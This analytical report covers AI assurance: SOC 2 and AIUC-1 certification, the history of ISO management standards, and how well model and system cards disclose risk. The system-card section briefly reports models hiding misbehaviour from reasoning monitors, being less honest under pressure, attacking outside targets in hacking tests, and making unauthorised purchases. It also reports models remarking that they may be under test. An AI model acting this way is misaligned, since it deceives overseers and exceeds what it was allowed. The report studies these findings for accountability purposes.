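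### AI in the criteria, and a certificate for agents

SOC 2 engagements still use criteria from 2017, which became compulsory for reporting periods ending on or after December 16, 2018 (Schneider Downs, *SOC 2 Reporting Standards Updated*). In 2022 the AICPA revised the points of focus but left the criteria alone (EY, 2022). In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft that would reorganise the criteria. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the draft includes new points of focus on AI governance, monitoring of models, management of training data and disclosure of AI-generated outputs. Other new points concern attacks, including data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.

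The AICPA will take comments until January 15, 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. Because the AI material is in points of focus, a company could probably meet the criteria without addressing all of it. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported in November that the AICPA is also consulting on the rules for the system description. For an AI product, the most useful change to those rules would be requiring companies to name the model versions behind the service.

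Even under the new criteria, an auditor could confirm that a company monitors its chatbot without assessing whether the chatbot's answers are good. A newer scheme, AIUC-1, includes tests of the product itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 as a certification for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in areas such as safety, security and reliability. An outside firm audits the company's controls once a year, and AIUC tests the agent every quarter in between. Schellman was the first firm AIUC approved to do the audits. The British standards company BSI also does them, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

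Retesting every quarter suits a product that changes often, but Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest retest. AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit. Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the requirements, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this to the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and inflated their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would bear the losses if a certified agent failed. That gives AIUC a reason to be strict about failures that lead to insurance claims, but less reason to care about harm to people who cannot claim.

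AIUC-1 has gained institutional support quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in June that companies in its public registry could display their AIUC-1 certificates there. The alliance is one of the scheme's technical contributors, so, as with SOC 2, the organization promoting the scheme had ties to it.

In October the AICPA joined AIUC in a combined offering, which The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). Buyers will need to distinguish SOC 2 from AIUC-1, because an accountant's opinion on a company's controls and a certificate for one of its agents can have different scopes. In December the AICPA put Amy Pawlicki,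 until then its vice-president for assurance innovation, in charge of coordinating its work on AI, according to O'Bannon's *AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki* (2026).

### Criteria, periods and readers

SOC 2 reports use common criteria, so buyers could compare them more easily than SAS 70 reports, and companies could keep the controls their engineers already used. A standard for AI labs could also set common criteria and let each lab keep its existing controls.

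The drawback is that the criteria change slowly. If the AICPA keeps to its timetable, the successors to the 2017 criteria will arrive ten years after them, while AI labs replace their models several times a year. Points of focus can change faster, but a lab can ignore a new one it finds inconvenient. A standard-setter could keep them optional but require each lab to list the ones it left out and explain why. Schellman's businesses with unusual needs would keep their flexibility, and readers would see how they used it.

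A Type 1 report would be of little use for AI, because a lab can change its release process the week after the auditor leaves. A Type 2 report is better because it covers a period of time, but a lab free to choose the period could avoid one in which its process failed. If reviews broke down in March, it could have the auditor look at April to June. Requiring each period to start the day after the last one ended would prevent this.

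Longer periods are also more likely to include rare events. If serious incidents occur at random about once a year, a three-month period has a 78 percent chance of containing none, compared with 37 percent for a full year. But a year is a long time to wait for information about a model, so annual reports on incident handling would work best alongside quarterly tests of the model itself.

Labs could accept a restricted report more readily than full publication, but restricted reports go to those with bargaining power. A bank can refuse to buy until it has read the SOC 2 report, while a patient who relied on a chatbot's advice about medicines can read only what the lab publishes. Two labs with clean opinions could publish almost identical SOC 3 reports even if one auditor had found no exceptions and the other a dozen. The public version for an AI lab should at least give the models and dates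 covered, the number of exceptions, and the controls the auditor could not test, since none of these would help a competitor or an attacker much.

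## The ISO route from company practice to certificate

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes management-system standards, which set requirements for how an organisation runs a process, not for how good its product is. A company that meets one can obtain a certificate, usually a page or two long, whereas a SOC 2 engagement produces a detailed report with an accountant's opinion. ISO 9001 covers quality, ISO 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 with the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers AI. ISO 9001 grew out of rules that military buyers imposed on their suppliers, and ISO 27001 grew out of a code that large British companies helped write from their own experience.

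### From weapons contracts to ISO 9000

After the Second World War, the US military had many separate specifications for the products it bought, and checking goods against them took a lot of inspection. Quality Digest reports that the military settled on a single standard for how contractors worked. If inspectors examined a contractor's procedures closely, they could spend less time on each product. The Department of Defense issued the standard, MIL-Q-9858, in 1959.

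Contractors wrote their own quality procedures. According to the text in Document Center's *MIL-Q-9858*, a government representative reviewed these procedures and could reject the programme whenever they failed to achieve their objectives. The military used companies' own routines as an accountability standard long before anyone suggested it for AI. It had a strong reason to be strict, because its own forces would receive any faulty equipment.

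NATO adopted the American provisions in 1968 as AQAP-1, and Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted it in 1970, according to the National Academies' *Elements of ISO 9000*. Suppliers had some say in later versions. According to a history of British defence standards on GlobalSpec, the ministry worked with an industry panel and trade associations on a revision finished in 1981, partly so that British contractors would not be at a disadvantage.

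Other British organisations had meanwhile begun to demand quality programmes from their suppliers, but each wanted something different. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published a common version for commercial use, BS 5750, in 1979. ISO adopted it almost unchanged in 1987 as ISO 9000, according to a University of Pittsburgh account. A supplier with thirty customers could now prepare for one set of requirements.

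The US military eventually gave up its own quality standard, MIL-Q-9858, for its descendant, ISO 9000. In February 1994 John Deutch, then an under secretary of defense, allowed the armed services and their suppliers to use ISO 9000 instead of the military quality specifications. Quality Digest's *International Standards* reports that the department retired MIL-Q-9858 in August 1995. Commercial buyers mostly rely on certificates from outside firms that the supplier hires and pays, so the examiner no longer works for the party that will suffer if the goods are bad.

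### Shell's manual and BS 7799

In 1993 Britain's Department of Trade and Industry (DTI), BSI and seven large companies produced *A Code of Practice for Information Security Management*. BSI's *Information Security* (2002) names the companies as BOC, BT, Marks and Spencer, Midland Bank, Nationwide Building Society, Shell and Unilever.

The companies behind the code wanted others to follow it because their computers were now connected to their suppliers' computers, and a virus could spread between them. The Independent's *New guidelines to safeguard computer data* reported that Marks and Spencer had joined the effort after a virus put a swear word on its screens. The retailer planned to write the code, which anyone could buy for £5, into all its suppliers' contracts. The Department of Trade and Industry estimated that security failures cost British business about £1.1 billion a year, half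 of it from disasters such as fires, floods and power failures.

Later sources trace the text to an internal manual at Shell. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27002*, a page on a specialist website, traces the British standard to an oil company's proprietary manual and refers to "the original Shell policy manual". TechTarget's *David Lacey*, a contributor biography, credits Lacey, who had managed security for Shell, with drafting the original text. Neither source cites a document from the time.

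Other accounts give Shell a smaller part. BSI and The Independent list it as one company among several. *Information Security Standards*, an academic paper on why companies adopted the standard, credits the DTI with prompting the code, in cooperation with Shell, major banks and others thought to be advanced in security. An article on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, says the code was based only "in part" on Shell's manual. It also mentions that a circle of security specialists had a collection of about a hundred baseline controls by the late 1980s.

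The most likely explanation is that Shell supplied a first draft and the others revised it, which would make the accounts compatible. Only comparing the two texts could show how much of Shell's wording survived. With that reservation, this is probably the clearest case of a company's internal practice becoming a world standard. But Shell contributed its instructions and not its records, so a reader of the code could learn what Shell thought a careful company should do but not whether Shell did it.

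Shell and its partners also had a reason to share their security practices, since better security at a supplier protected them directly. AI labs mostly lack this incentive. A lab gains less when a competitor reviews its own updates more carefully, though it may still benefit, since a scandal at one lab can bring regulation to all of them.

The code became British Standard BS 7799 in 1995. It only recommended measures, which made it hard for auditors to certify that a company had followed it, so in 1998 BSI added a Part 2 with auditable requirements for managing security. ISO adopted the recommendations in 2000 as ISO/IEC 17799, now ISO 27002, and the requirements in 2005 as ISO 27001. In CIO's *Standards für IT-Sicherheit*, Alicia Clay of the US standards agency NIST recalled that many national bodies would have preferred to publish the recommendations as a technical report, which carries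 less weight. The material that probably came from Shell survives mainly as guidance, because ISO 27001 lists the controls in an annex but its requirements cover how a company chooses and runs them.

Companies adapted the code to their own work, as its drafters intended. ICL Pathway's *Security Management Procedures* (1999) took most of its controls from BS 7799 and added guidance for local conditions. ICL Pathway supplied Horizon, the accounting system whose faulty figures contributed to the wrongful convictions of hundreds of British sub-postmasters. The procedures show that the company had adopted the code on paper, but they are no evidence that its staff followed them, let alone that Horizon's figures were right.

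### A stricter certificate that few companies bought

The British government helped write the code but made little use of it as a customer. In December 1993 a member of parliament asked departments whether they had put it into their contracts with technology suppliers. The DTI's minister answered that a supplier's adoption of the code would be "evidence that security is taken seriously" (Hansard (1993)), but that the department's tenders had their own requirements. Hansard also records that the Home Office pointed to the government's existing security rules.

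The DTI then tried to create a demanding certificate. In ordinary certification, an accreditation body approves a certifying firm, and the firm chooses which of its employees conduct the audit. Under the DTI's scheme, c:cure, each auditor also had to pass a personal assessment. The department expected the two kinds of certificate to compete and customers to prefer the more rigorous one.

*Resistance and power in a security certification scheme* (Silva, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) traces the scheme's history through interviews with 14 people involved. The UK Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) put £1 million into the scheme and launched it in April 1998. After that, the scheme had to support itself by selling guides, charging certified companies an annual fee and taking 12 percent of each audit fee. A former DTI official recalled a target of 20 to 30 certificates in the first year and 60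 in the second. Auditors issued 3 in 1999, and the total had reached 10 by July 2000. The scheme closed that October.

Having two routes to a certificate for the same standard confused many companies. BSI managed c:cure while also selling the cheaper alternative. A bank's security chief told the researchers that his company did not need certificates, because its contracts already required partners to match the standard and gave it the right to audit them. Silva and colleagues put most of the blame on a lack of legitimacy. Companies doubted that the DTI had really consulted industry, and the scheme's sponsors could not force them to join.

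Low awareness may explain as much of the outcome. In a 1998 survey of 1,000 British organisations, only 25 percent had heard of BS 7799 and 5 percent planned to seek certification, so any scheme would have struggled. The outcome is still a warning for anyone designing a rigorous certificate for AI labs, such as one whose auditors must pass an exam in testing models. If customers accept any certificate, labs will tend to buy the cheapest. The Pentagon avoided this problem by writing its standard into its contracts.

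### How a management system works

ISO 42001 uses the same cycle as the quality and security standards. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, as the certifying firm Schellman explains. The lab whose assistant stopped warning users about dangerous combinations of medicines could apply it like this:

1. **Policy.** Senior managers commit the lab to preventing harm from bad medical advice and name the people responsible.
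2. **Risk assessment.** Staff list what could go wrong, how likely it is and how serious. One entry is that shorter answers may omit safety warnings. The standard also requires the lab to assess possible effects on individuals and society.
3. **Chosen controls.** The lab decides to put 200 questions written by pharmacists to every new version before release. It compares its controls with a list in the standard's annex, and records which of those it uses, which it leaves out and why. This record is the statement of applicability.
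4. **Internal audit.** Employees who do not run the release process check whether it works as planned. They find that 3 of the last 40 releases skipped the pharmacists' questions.
5. **Management review.** Senior managers consider the audit, recent incidents and any changes in the business, and decide what to improve.
6. **Correction.** Engineers find out why the three releases skipped the test, change the release software so that it blocks any untested version, and later confirm that the block works.

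The lab then repeats the process. Engineers already keep records that can help. Internal auditors can use change records to see which releases skipped a test, and a postmortem can document a correction.

The standard does not prescribe the pharmacists' questions or any other test. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". A lab chooses its tests based on its risk assessment, so it will not test for a danger that the assessment omits. Staff may also identify a risk and decide to accept it. Two certified labs can therefore tolerate very different amounts of danger.

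### From standard to certificate

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. A lab hires a certification body, whose auditors read the lab's documents, then visit to check whether staff follow them. An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* describes this arrangement for Amazon's cloud business. Schellman issued the certificate, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredited Schellman. ANAB belongs to the International Accreditation Forum, so other members' countries recognise the certificate.

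According to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, now sets rules for firms that certify AI management systems, including how competent their auditors must be and how to calculate how long an audit should take. This should make certificates from different firms more comparable. But nobody in this process has to test a model. The certifier examines how the lab manages its AI, and the accreditor examines how the certifier works.

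A certificate normally lasts three years. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), which it issued to the software company Automation Anywhere under ISO 42001, runs from October 21, 2025 to October 21, 2028. During that time, A-LIGN monitors the company through surveillance audits, which are shorter visits that certifiers usually make once a year. The auditors look at part of the system, check that the company has fixed earlier faults, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. A company therefore can't abandon its procedures once it has passed, as it could after a Type 1 report. However, a lab that updates its assistant every week would release about 50 updates between visits.

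Certificates can include explicit statements of their limits. EY CertifyPoint (2026) certified the quality management system of Google's cloud business under ISO 9001. The certificate covers how Google develops, deploys and supports Google Cloud Platform and Google Workspace software for enterprise customers. Because auditors work from samples, EY CertifyPoint disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization being certified". It also forbids Google from using the certificate to label products. A vendor that advertised an "ISO-certified model" would repeat the mistake of vendors that called themselves "SAS 70 certified".

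### Which AI companies hold ISO 42001 certificates

Several large AI developers hold one, but they differ in what they disclose about its scope:

- **Anthropic.** Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate from Schellman in January 2025 without stating which systems it covered. The company also lists it in a support article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its service for developers. The entry in Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives no scope either.
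- **Google.** The certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. The cloud business first announced certification in December 2024, in a post by Manfra (2024), *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*.
- **Microsoft.** Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* gives the scope as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. The company has also announced certification for Security Copilot and for Azure AI Foundry Models, through which it sells access to models.
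- **IBM.** The certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models, according to Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*.
- **Cohere.** The Canadian developer lists the standard in Cohere's *Trust Center*.

OpenAI does not appear to hold an ISO 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists certificates for information security and privacy, and SOC 2 reports, but not ISO 42001. The certificates in OpenAI's *Trust Portal* do not include it either. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists ISO 42001 among the standards the company refers to, but referring to a standard requires no audit. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) contains only a security questionnaire that xAI filled in itself.

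The stated scopes mostly cover products on sale. None mentions unreleased research models like the one behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so a customer who sees the developer's name on a certificate should not assume that the certificate covers such models.

Scope can also make the same model look certified from one seller and uncertified from another. Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* notes that Azure AI Foundry Models includes OpenAI's models. A pharmacy chain could buy a model from Microsoft under a certified management system, or buy the same model from OpenAI, which lists no such certificate. The model's answers about medicines might be identical. Microsoft's certificate covers how Microsoft runs its service, but not how OpenAI trained the model or the pharmacy's own app. AWS tells its customers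 that they do not become certified by association.

IBM completed the process in under three months, and the auditors found no failures to meet the standard. Gauthier and Leist, who work for IBM, take this as proof of mature governance. It could equally mean that a company with a large compliance department finds the requirements easy. To tell which explanation is right, a reader would need to know how often other applicants fail.

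Anthropic's experience shows that a certificate can guarantee little about a model's behaviour. In its announcement, the company listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements. The faults that degraded Claude's answers began seven months later. The standard allows for failures as long as the company finds and corrects their causes, so the faults do not show that Anthropic broke it, even if the affected services were in scope. But no one could have learned from the certificate how often Claude gave wrong answers, or whether the August version was worse than the July one.

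### Whether certification changes conduct

Certified companies often perform better than others, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to seek certificates. If certified labs averaged 2 serious incidents a year and uncertified labs averaged 5, certification would seem to prevent 3. But if the same labs had averaged 3 and 5.5 before any of them was certified, the first group would have improved by 1 and the second by 0.5, so certification could account for at most half an incident a year. Even that half might be due to a new safety chief who both sought the certificate and improved the testing.

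Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, dealt with part of this problem by matching companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe, so the faster growth could still be due to ambitious managers who both seek a certificate and expand the business. The study also did not measure the quality of what the companies made.

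Certification may help a company grow without improving its work. Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, followed American factories over 11 years. Certified factories grew faster, but operational improvements did not explain the difference. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers, which suggests that the certificate attracted customers who had little other information. Buyers of AI models often lack such information too.

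The best evidence that certification can change conduct is about pollution. Potoski and Prakash studied ISO 14001, the management-system standard for environmental performance, in two 2005 papers. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* examined about 3,700 American facilities and found that certification improved compliance with government regulations. *Covenants with Weak Swords* examined more than 3,000 facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others. The researchers accounted for earlier performance and modelled each facility's decision to seek certification, although such models depend on assumptions about why facilities seek it.

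These results are encouraging because ISO 14001, like ISO 42001, sets no limit on the harm itself. But American factories already had regulators who set pollution limits and recorded violations, and the standard may have helped managers meet those limits. AI labs have far fewer outside limits to meet.

An average can also hide companies that get certified without putting the standard into practice. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that, among facilities certified to ISO 14001, those that had implemented the standard thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that had implemented it poorly. At an AI lab with poor implementation, a compliance officer might update the risk assessment the week before an audit, but engineers might not consult it before a launch.

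The evidence on information security is less direct. *Information Security and Value Creation* (Podrecca and colleagues, 2022) assessed ISO 27001 by the profitability, productivity and sales of listed American companies, none of which shows whether a company suffered fewer break-ins. Counting reported breaches would not show this either, because a company with better monitoring may discover and report more of them. Likewise, a newly certified AI lab that looks harder for harmful answers could report twice as many in its first year even as its model became safer.

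There are also too few frontier labs for studies of this kind. With half a dozen companies, one bad year at one of them could reverse the result. A law requiring audits of every large developer would remove the bias that arises when better labs are the ones that choose to be audited, but it would leave no unaudited labs for comparison. Researchers would have to compare each lab with its own past, so regulators would need to start counting incidents before the first audits.

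## Model cards and system cards

An ISO certificate covers how a lab manages its work. A buyer who wants to know about one particular model usually turns to its model card. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted people choosing between models to be able to compare them on fairness as well as accuracy, and they also hoped to help regulators work out what to ask. The proposal has nine sections, which *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes in more detail:

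- **Model details:** version, release date, type, licence and a contact.
- **Intended use:** what the developer built the model for.
- **Factors:** groups of people or conditions across which results may vary.
- **Metrics:** what the developer measured and how it calculated the figures.
- **Evaluation data:** the data behind the test results.
- **Training data:** the data the model learned from.
- **Quantitative analyses:** the results, broken down by the factors.
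- **Ethical considerations:** sensitive data, foreseen risks and what the developer did about them.
- **Caveats and recommendations:** anything else a user should know.

The paper included complete cards for two models, one that detected smiles and one that detected toxic comments. Each model did a single job, so its card could report how often the model failed and for whom. For example, if one photo in ten shows an older person, a smile detector could be wrong on 5 percent of photos overall, but on 4 percent of photos of younger people and 14 percent of photos of older people. The breakdown by group is the most useful part of such a card because the overall figure hides this difference.

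### From model card to system card

A chat assistant is used for many tasks, and the developer adds filters and standing instructions that change the model's behaviour. Labs therefore began to publish system cards, which cover the product as well as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. The two names refer to one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos has looser limits in biology and cybersecurity and is for vetted users. The card covers the model's capabilities, resistance to misuse, honesty and welfare.

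Developers use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) refers to itself as "this model card" in its second paragraph. Google DeepMind puts full results in a safety report and a summary in a model card.

Safety frameworks and risk reports are easy to confuse with cards. A safety framework is a policy about future models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for instance, describes how the company identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, checks whether a model has reached one, and plans to respond. A risk report argues that the risk from a lab's present models and safeguards is acceptable. Anthropic publishes risk reports on a separate schedule from its cards. Its August 2026 report covers all the company's models as of July 15, and each new card explains how the new model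 changes that assessment.

A lab with a weak framework could publish an excellent card. The card would accurately report the model's dangerous capabilities, and the framework would allow the lab to release the model anyway.

### Four developers compared

The leading labs now publish their cards on time. Anthropic's policy is to publish a card with each release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, the same day as the model. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on September 30 as "rolling out soon". Google opened it to everyone on October 13, as Kavukcuoglu wrote that day, and the model's card has the same date. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 is dated April 7, 2026.

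A card published on time can still be wrong. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores on September 22 because it had misconfigured the test, so anyone who relied on the original card had incorrect figures for 19 days. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 two days after release, in part because some charts were labeled with the wrong version of the model. Both companies logged these changes at the front of the card, where a buyer can see them.

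It is harder to tell which version of a model a result describes. Anthropic tested the final version unless otherwise noted. For much of its weapons testing, it used an earlier version trained without the usual refusals, because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but the results reveal less about the product on sale. Anthropic's card also describes Mythos inconsistently, with "more permissive safeguards" in the summary and "no safeguards" ten pages later. xAI offers Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several working together, and tested the single agent unless it states otherwise. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that Google may update a card as it revises the model, so a reader needs to keep track of both.

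Test conditions can change a result more than the choice of model does. OpenAI tested its models on simulated office work and counted unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases. Its older GPT-5.6 Sol produced them in 18.8 percent of cases without OpenAI's policy on when to ask for the user's approval, and in 8.0 percent with it. A lab could truthfully report either figure in its card. OpenAI reports both, but it ran many of its other safety tests only without the product's safeguards, and often on deliberately difficult cases. As the company points out, the error rates from those tests are a poor guide to ordinary use.

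OpenAI and Anthropic both report unfavourable findings about their own models. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its recent models. OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor at hiding misbehaviour from the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI also published findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on cheating and overreach. The list of dangerous capabilities in xAI's card includes weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation but not automated AI research, which the other three labs all assess, and a reader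 would notice the omission only by comparing the cards.

The amount of outside testing also varies. Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house, though METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, tested the model's ability to speed up AI research and reached a similar view. Google's report has a section on independent testing for each kind of misuse it covers. OpenAI gives the most useful detail in its account of a test by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of the model's samples included a remark that it might be under test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had found were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI would have badly misled readers if it had reported only that Apollo tested the model and found little misbehaviour, even though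 that statement is true.

### Late, thin and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities and limits. A spokesperson said on April 2 that the card was "forthcoming", and Fortune (2025) reported a week later that it still had not appeared. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16, about three weeks after the launch. Fortune then quoted an AI governance expert who called the card meager, and it also reported similar criticism of Meta's card for Llama 4.

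Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's index of them, doesn't show that the Gemini 2.5 Pro card was late. The index gives a single date for each card, and for this one it is June 27, 2025, the date of an update. It is also unclear when the first version of xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared. xAI launched the model in July, and the card reads "Last updated: August 20, 2025".

Developers sometimes release a model to users without a card because of how they classify it. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model". Google's index has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and Google explains in a footnote that it released the model "as an experimental model only".

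A card can also have every expected heading and still lack information its users need. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) published a card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots understand their surroundings. The "Known Limitations" section refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. Someone planning to use the robotics model in a warehouse robot would want to know how it misjudges distances or moving objects.

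### Studies of completeness

*What's documented in AI?* (2024), the largest study of published cards, analysed about 32,000 on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most often, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads rose moderately. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to publish a card, but not necessarily to be candid in it. Most models on Hugging Face come from small teams, so these findings may not hold at large labs.

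Frontier labs differ widely in how much they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven developers had published about one model each. Anthropic had reported more than ten evaluations of Claude 4 Opus on biological and chemical weapons, over 16 pages, while DeepSeek had reported none for R1.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators, each a kind of information they could disclose. One indicator in the first edition, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), was the wages developers pay the people who prepare their data. The average score was 37 for 10 developers in October 2023. It rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 for 13 developers in December 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).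 Greater secrecy may explain part of the fall, but the researchers had changed the indicators, made several stricter, and added companies they had never scored before, so the last two averages do not measure the same thing. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports and the index team wrote the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI.

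In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five a D or D-. The grades are a rough guide to openness but don't measure how complete the cards are. One of the ten indicators in that category is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a political position. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

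Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers what happens after release, based on a review of more than 150 documents from 13 developers. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. A better card would not fill that gap, because a lab writes the card before most people have used the model.

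### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part.

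The law specifies what a lab must report but not the format, so a lab can comply by putting the information in a system card or model card. Because the threshold is a quantity of computation, a lab cannot avoid the requirement by calling a model experimental. But outsiders rarely know how much computation a lab used, so they may be unable to tell whether a lab that published no report was required to publish one.

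New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and it does not prescribe a template either.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a fixed format. Its Model Documentation Form has set entries for details such as the model's size, training data and energy use. Companies that sign the code keep this information up to date and provide it to the EU's AI Office on request, and part of it to businesses that build on the model, but they do not have to publish it. For the most powerful models, they also send the AI Office a safety and security report, and publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, has separate headings for what such a report contains and when the developer updates it.

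Officials receive the European form, which has fixed entries, while the public gets the document with the loosest format. Partnership on AI objects to this trend and argues that private disclosure alone cannot create public trust. Publishing part of the European form would address this with little extra work, since labs that signed the code already have to collect the information.

### How far outsiders can rely on a card

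Of the five records considered here, cards are the weakest example of a record that engineers keep for their own use. Managers at a lab need the test results to decide on a launch, but they don't need the card, which staff write to explain the decision to others. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison of cards and safety reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, concludes that where the reasoning from measurement to safety claim is incomplete, readers get a summary of the company's judgement and can only partly trace the decision behind it. The use test for banks' internal ratings would exclude a document like this.

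Outsiders can check some of what a card reports. Anyone can compare a card's date with the model's release date, and customers can repeat some tests on a model they can buy. They cannot repeat tests that Anthropic ran on a version without refusals, or tests that OpenAI ran without its safeguards. Readers depend on outside testers to check those results, and on whether the testers can publish their own findings.

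The easiest way to make a card look good is to leave something out, such as an unflattering test score. Few readers will notice the omission in a 200-page document.

Disclosure takes little extra work because labs already publish cards. But Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered most of the bad news in their September cards, and they might volunteer less if customers or courts used it against them.

Cards could be more than publicity if they shared three features of a company's annual accounts. Accounts are also written for outsiders, but investors rely on them because the law fixes their contents and deadline and someone has to sign them. If every card had a line for medical safety, the lab whose assistant omitted warnings about medicines would have had to enter a score or write "not tested". A pharmacy chain that read "not tested" would know to run its own tests. A deadline would make a late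 card a breach of the rules, and a signature would make a particular person answerable for a false entry.

California's SB 53 already does part of this by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should reassure a lab that reports an uncertain result honestly. But it does not cover statements about ordinary faults, such as missing drug warnings. A signature also can't do much about vague language. A claim like "performs well on health questions" is almost impossible to prove false, unlike "94 percent on these 200 questions, tested on August 20."

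### Fields to standardise now

The best fields to standardize first are those that contain a date, name, version or number. At least one large lab already publishes most of this information, so other large labs could too.

| Field | What the lab would enter | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The model's release, the card's first publication and every later change | Google's index has only the latest date for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
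| Coverage | Every version and mode on offer, including previews | xAI tested Grok 4.20 mostly as a single agent |
| Conditions | For each result, the version tested and the safeguards in place | One OpenAI model scored 18.8 or 8.0 percent depending on its instructions |
| Setbacks | Each reported test on which the model did worse than its predecessor | Anthropic and OpenAI already report some |
| Outside testers | Names, days of access, version tested and freedom to publish | Apollo had three days with Astra |
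| Limitations | Known faults of this model, without referring to another card | Google's robotics card refers to a general-purpose model |
| Gaps | Risks the lab did not test for, and why | xAI's list of dangerous capabilities omits automated AI research |

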